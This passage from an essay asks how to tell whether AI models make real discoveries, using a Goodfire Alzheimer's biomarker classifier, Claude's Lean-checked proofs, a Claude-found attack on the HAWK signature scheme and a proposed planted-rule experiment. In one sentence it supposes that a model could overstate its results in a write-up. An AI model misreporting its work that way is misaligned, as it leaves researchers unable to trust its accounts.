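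The researchers then tested the idea without the large model. They computed seven measures of fragment length for each of 354 regions of the genome, or 2,478 measures in all. They kept the 11 that proved useful most consistently across random resamples of the patients, and fitted a logistic regression to them. They tested it on 25 people from a different study, and fitted similar regressions to the measures that earlier researchers had used. The score is the chance of ranking a patient above a healthy person, so 0.5 is guessing:

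| Measures used | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Goodfire also applied its final classifier to patients with Parkinson's disease, where it scored 0.51. This suggests that the classifier doesn't just detect brain disease in general.

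These results make fragment length worth studying but don't establish it as a sign of Alzheimer's. The intervals for fragment length and methylation overlap widely. If the true score is 0.78, a test on 100 patients and 100 healthy people would narrow the interval to roughly 0.72 to 0.84. A larger test still wouldn't show why fragment length predicts the disease. Goodfire points out that the link could come from the disease itself or from a difference in how the data were collected. To tell these apart, researchers could collect and process blood from patients and healthy people in the same way, and test the same 11 measures.

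Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, published later in 2026, says that the company "discovered a previously-unknown class of Alzheimer's biomarkers". A test on 25 people is too small to support such a firm claim. The detector relied on something its trainers hadn't expected, but we don't yet know whether it had found a fact about Alzheimer's.

### Checking by proof

A computer can confirm a mathematical proof without new data by checking every step, if the proof is written in a formal language such as Lean. The check is the same whether a person or a model found the proof.

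To claim a discovery, someone has to show that the result is new as well as correct. The AI company Anthropic reports that its model Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in 11 days, but the theorem was already known to be true because Andrew Wiles had proved it in 1995. Anthropic says that when Claude found a new result in number theory, it searched 54 papers to see whether the result was already known, looked for counterexamples, and proved the result again from scratch. Two of the company's mathematicians then examined the work and how it related to earlier research, while Claude and another member of staff wrote a version that Lean could check.

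Experts can also confirm a discovery directly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used Claude to find an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack does not affect any system now in use. According to The Hacker News (2026), HAWK's designers confirmed that the attack roughly halves the block size needed to recover a secret key, and withdrew the scheme from the US standards process. The number of steps in such an attack grows roughly exponentially with block size, so halving the block size reduces 2¹²⁰ steps to about 2⁶⁰. The designers' confirmation is especially good evidence because they had a strong reason to look for a mistake.

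Novelty was easier to establish for this attack than for the result in number theory, since HAWK's designers would hardly have kept the scheme in the standards process if they had already known of the attack. Both results are good evidence that models can find things nobody knew, but they don't settle whether the models know them. A computer check can assure mathematicians that a theorem is true before any of them understands why. Someone who holds that only people know things could say that people learned the theorem was true when they read the check, and will learn why when they understand the proof. Researchers could measure what understanding the proof adds by teaching it to some mathematicians and testing whether they solve related problems better than colleagues who know only that the theorem is true.

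Computer-checked proofs can also count against a claimed discovery. In August 2026 the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2026) drew attention to such a proof by Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry about a quantum algorithm that Simon had proposed. The proof shows that the work the algorithm requires, divided by its chance of success, is at least 2^(n/9), which grows exponentially with the problem size n.

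### Hiding a human discovery from the model

Researchers can also test whether a model can make discoveries by giving it a problem that people recently solved but whose solution it hasn't seen. For example, they could ask it to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, and measure how much of the human method's gain it achieves.

The model must not already know of the human method, or its success would be little evidence that it could have invented the method itself. Such a test soon becomes unusable, because the solution ends up in the next models' training data.

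A model might do worse on such a test than in mathematics, because it would learn more slowly that an idea had failed. A proof checker such as Lean rejects a faulty step at once, but testing a training method requires training models with it, and a small improvement can be luck. A model could also overstate its results in a write-up, whereas Lean would reject a proof with a gap. Failure on one such task wouldn't show that models can't make discoveries in experimental fields.

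### An experiment with two teams

The studies above used different models and standards, so they can't show how the five kinds of model compare. To compare them directly, one team could hide rules in data, and a second team that didn't know the rules could train all five kinds of model on it.

The planting team would draw four rules at random from a long list that includes weighted sums, nested yes-or-no tests, products of columns and sums modulo a prime number, so that the rules wouldn't all suit the same kind of model. Each rule would involve an intermediate quantity that never appears in the records, like the number of guests in the hotel example. The team would also prepare a fifth set of records with random answers and no rule. It would give a sealed copy of the rules to someone outside both teams before handing over any records.

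The training team would first study the records for two days without fitting any models. Its members would then forecast 1,000 new cases for each rule and write down what they thought the rule was. If they had already found a rule, it would drop out of the comparison, since a model couldn't then know it when its trainers didn't. Otherwise they would train one model of each kind, with the transformer reading the records as text, and hand over the finished models for testing:

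| Standard | Test | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Better prediction | Forecasts of the 1,000 new cases | The model scores better than the training team |
| Hidden knowledge | Probes and interventions on the intermediate quantity | Changing the quantity inside the model changes its answers as the rule predicts |
| Something like belief | Accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use | The model meets all four conditions at levels set in advance |
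| Human knowledge | Lessons based on each model | People who take the lesson do better than people who study only the records |

The planting team can calculate the intermediate quantity for every case, so it would have the labelled examples that probes need. As controls, it would run the same probes on untrained networks and on the raw inputs. If a model has nothing to test, such as a fitted line, which has no internal state that marks a claim as true, the team would record "not testable" instead of a failure.

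The lessons would need six groups of about thirty people for each rule, one for each kind of model and one control group. The same 180 people could take part for all four rules if they changed groups for each one. Before the lessons, readers would try to work out each rule from a printout of the model within a time limit. This would show whether the training team could have learned the rule by reading its own model.

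Four rules, five models and four standards give up to 80 results. If a pass requires a lead of two standard errors, about two of the 80 would pass by luck. The records without a rule are a further check, because any knowledge a test finds there is a false alarm.

The planting team could also add a predictable mistake, for example by reversing the recorded answer whenever three irrelevant columns are all +1, which would affect one case in eight. The team would then score each model against both the true rule and the faulty records. If the true rule is a weighted sum, linear regression can't represent the mistake. With enough records, it would learn three quarters of each correct weight, so its answers would be too small but have the right sign in every case. A flexible network with enough records would learn the mistake along with the rule. It would match the faulty records better than the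 regression does, but would get the wrong answer under the true rule in about one case in eight.

A second round could replace the planted rules with measurements that nobody has made yet. The training team would seal each model's predictions, for instance about the strength of alloys that no one has produced, and a laboratory would then make the alloys and test them.
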